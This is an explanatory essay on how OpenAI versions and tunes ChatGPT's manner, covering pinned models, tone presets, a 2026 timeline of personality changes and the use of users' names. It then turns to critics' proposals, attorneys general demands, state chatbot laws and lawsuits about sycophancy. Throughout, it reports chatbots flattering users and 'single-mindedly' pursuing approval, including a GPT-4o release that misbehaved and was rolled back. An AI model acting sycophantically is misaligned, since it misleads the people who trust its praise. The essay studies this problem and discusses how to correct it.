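OpenAI has sometimes given businesses more time to switch models. They could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, 2026, seven weeks after other users lost it (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Administrators at some organizations can also turn on selected older models for a limited transition period (OpenAI, *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). The extra time helps people who need to adjust their work more than it helps people who are attached to one model.

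Developers can get more stability by "pinning" a version. They use OpenAI's programming interface to request a model version with a fixed date, instead of a name such as "chatgpt-4o-latest", which refers to the newest version. They can then test a new version before adopting it. But a pinned version keeps its faults as well as its familiar behavior, and the lab has to keep it running. People who use the ChatGPT app have less control because OpenAI can change a model without changing its name, as it did twice with GPT-5.2 Instant in early 2026.

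Tone settings let people choose a style that suits them. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a warmer default model and easier customization. SD Times listed eight styles: Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid, Quirky, Cynical and Nerdy. OpenAI said it based the options on how people already steered the model.

Settings work well for differences in taste, such as whether a chatbot uses emoji, where neither choice is likely to hurt anyone. A setting for agreeableness would be much less useful against sycophancy, because it would leave the decision to users, and those who believe a chatbot's praise have no reason to ask for less of it.

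Most people keep the default. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default thinking effort to medium, it added startup notices and a visible control, yet most users stayed on medium. The Decoder says ChatGPT users largely ignored the menu of models, and it doubts that more controls make the product better. If only 5% of people change a setting, the lab's default still determines what the other 95% get.

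Settings also give the lab more to test. If warmth and emoji use each had three levels, ChatGPT's eight styles would produce 72 combinations. A fault in one style can reach the others, as when goblin metaphors spread from the Nerdy style.

OpenAI built GPT-5 so that people wouldn't have to choose a model, but later gave them more control. In August 2026 it gave paying users a slider for how much the model should think, and in September it stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers to a slower model, except for safety reasons. The August update also made a useful improvement by giving quick and slow answers a more consistent tone, so that moving the slider wouldn't feel like talking to a different model.

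### Was ChatGPT overcorrecting in 2026?

OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's manner about once a month for much of 2026:

| Date | Model | Main change in manner |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teaser phrases |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer unnecessary emoji, more personalization |
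| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |
| July 6 | GPT-5.5 Instant Mini | Less repetitive, with a better-judged tone |
| August 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused, and corrects users when agreeing wouldn't help |
| December | ChatGPT | Uses people's names again |

Most of these OpenAI changes concern different habits, and several reduce padding, which looks like ordinary tuning. A series of corrections doesn't by itself show that the company keeps overshooting, which would mean going past the target with one change and having to pull back with the next.

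The first two are more ambiguous. OpenAI made the model more conversational and then, 19 days later, more measured, but a reply can be both, and OpenAI didn't present the later change as a correction. Altman called it "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

Emoji are a better example of a reversal. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o was using more of them and asked users what they thought. Two months later it said an update used slightly fewer, and in May 2026 it was still removing unnecessary ones.

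Names are the clearest case, because OpenAI admitted it. Keverenge reports that some users complained in September that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name. After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, one user said it hadn't used their name in six conversations. In another case, it used generic pet names even though it remembered the user's preferred nickname. OpenAI's Justin Bleuel said the company had given its instruction about names to "the previous model".

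That wording suggests that OpenAI may have written the instruction for a model that overused names and then kept it for GPT-6.2, which either needed it less or followed it more strictly. If so, OpenAI made the kind of mistake that Anthropic wants to prevent by limiting instructions to particular models. Some users said ChatGPT told them it had instructions to avoid names, but a model's account of its own instructions isn't reliable evidence.

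A lab can learn from complaints which way to move, but not how far. Suppose ChatGPT uses names in 90% of replies and people would, on average, like 20%. A correction that is 25% too strong lowers the rate to 2.5%. If the next one is also 25% too strong, the rate rises to about 24%. The rate can therefore get close to the target after a few attempts, even if each one overshoots. The errors would keep growing only if each correction were more than twice as strong as it should be.

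Users differ in how often they want to hear their names. People who dislike it complained in September, and people who like it complained in November. Someone will object even at the best average rate, so a lab that responds to whichever group is loudest could keep reversing its changes. It would do better to count how often each version uses names in replayed conversations, which is easy and costs little, and to ask a random sample of users how often they want to hear theirs.

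### What outsiders demand, and what the law requires

Outside critics want labs to do more than correct their mistakes. In November 2025 Georgetown Law (2025) published 17 proposals on sycophancy, written by former government officials. They include recalling a chatbot if the company can't control dangerous sycophancy, disclosing who approved each release, and publishing sycophancy tests before rollouts. Companies would also keep a public log of incidents and notify users who received harmful sycophantic answers. The officials doubt that companies will adopt such measures voluntarily, because some could reduce revenue.

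One proposal gives 24 hours as an example deadline for responding to high-risk answers. A lab could meet that deadline with a system prompt patch, but OpenAI's full rollback of GPT-4o took about a day by itself. The deadline would also mean little unless the rules defined when the 24 hours start, since OpenAI took two days to decide that GPT-4o was misbehaving.

A lab that recalls one version of a chatbot will usually give people another, so a useful recall rule would require the lab to test the replacement too.

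In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, sent a letter with similar demands to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The companies had until January 16, 2026, to commit to changes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter, as quoted by Inside Investigator, defined a sycophantic answer partly as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval".

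A letter from attorneys general demanded safety tests before release and well-documented recall procedures, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). 9to5Mac's *Apple among companies warned by 42 Attorneys General* also lists demands for independent audits, public incident logs and the separation of safety decisions from revenue goals. The attorneys general argued that some companies might already have broken the law, but their letter created no new obligations.

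In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement. The orders are part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, so they require information but no changes to the products. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that such studies often take years to produce a public report.

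The binding rules come mostly from states and apply to "companion" chatbots, which offer humanlike social interaction. New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, also lets private individuals sue. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), California requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, have procedures to prevent harmful content about subjects such as suicide, and report to the state each year. Some of these duties don't begin until July 2027.

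Oregon and Washington have passed chatbot laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes them as a new generation of rules that also cover chatbot design and efforts to increase engagement. Oregon will require interruptions in conversations, and Washington will prohibit a detailed list of manipulative behaviors, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). A lab whose chatbot falls under Washington's law will have to make sure that a warmer personality doesn't break those rules. But the main duties in the four laws concern what a chatbot does and what its users know, not the staged rollouts, published sycophancy tests and recall procedures that critics want.

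Lawsuits could go further, because a settlement with OpenAI could include rules on testing and recalls that bind the company even if no legislature has adopted them. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, British Columbia did so in September, and eight more US states followed in October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The October suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Oregon announced its own $2.035 billion action in November.
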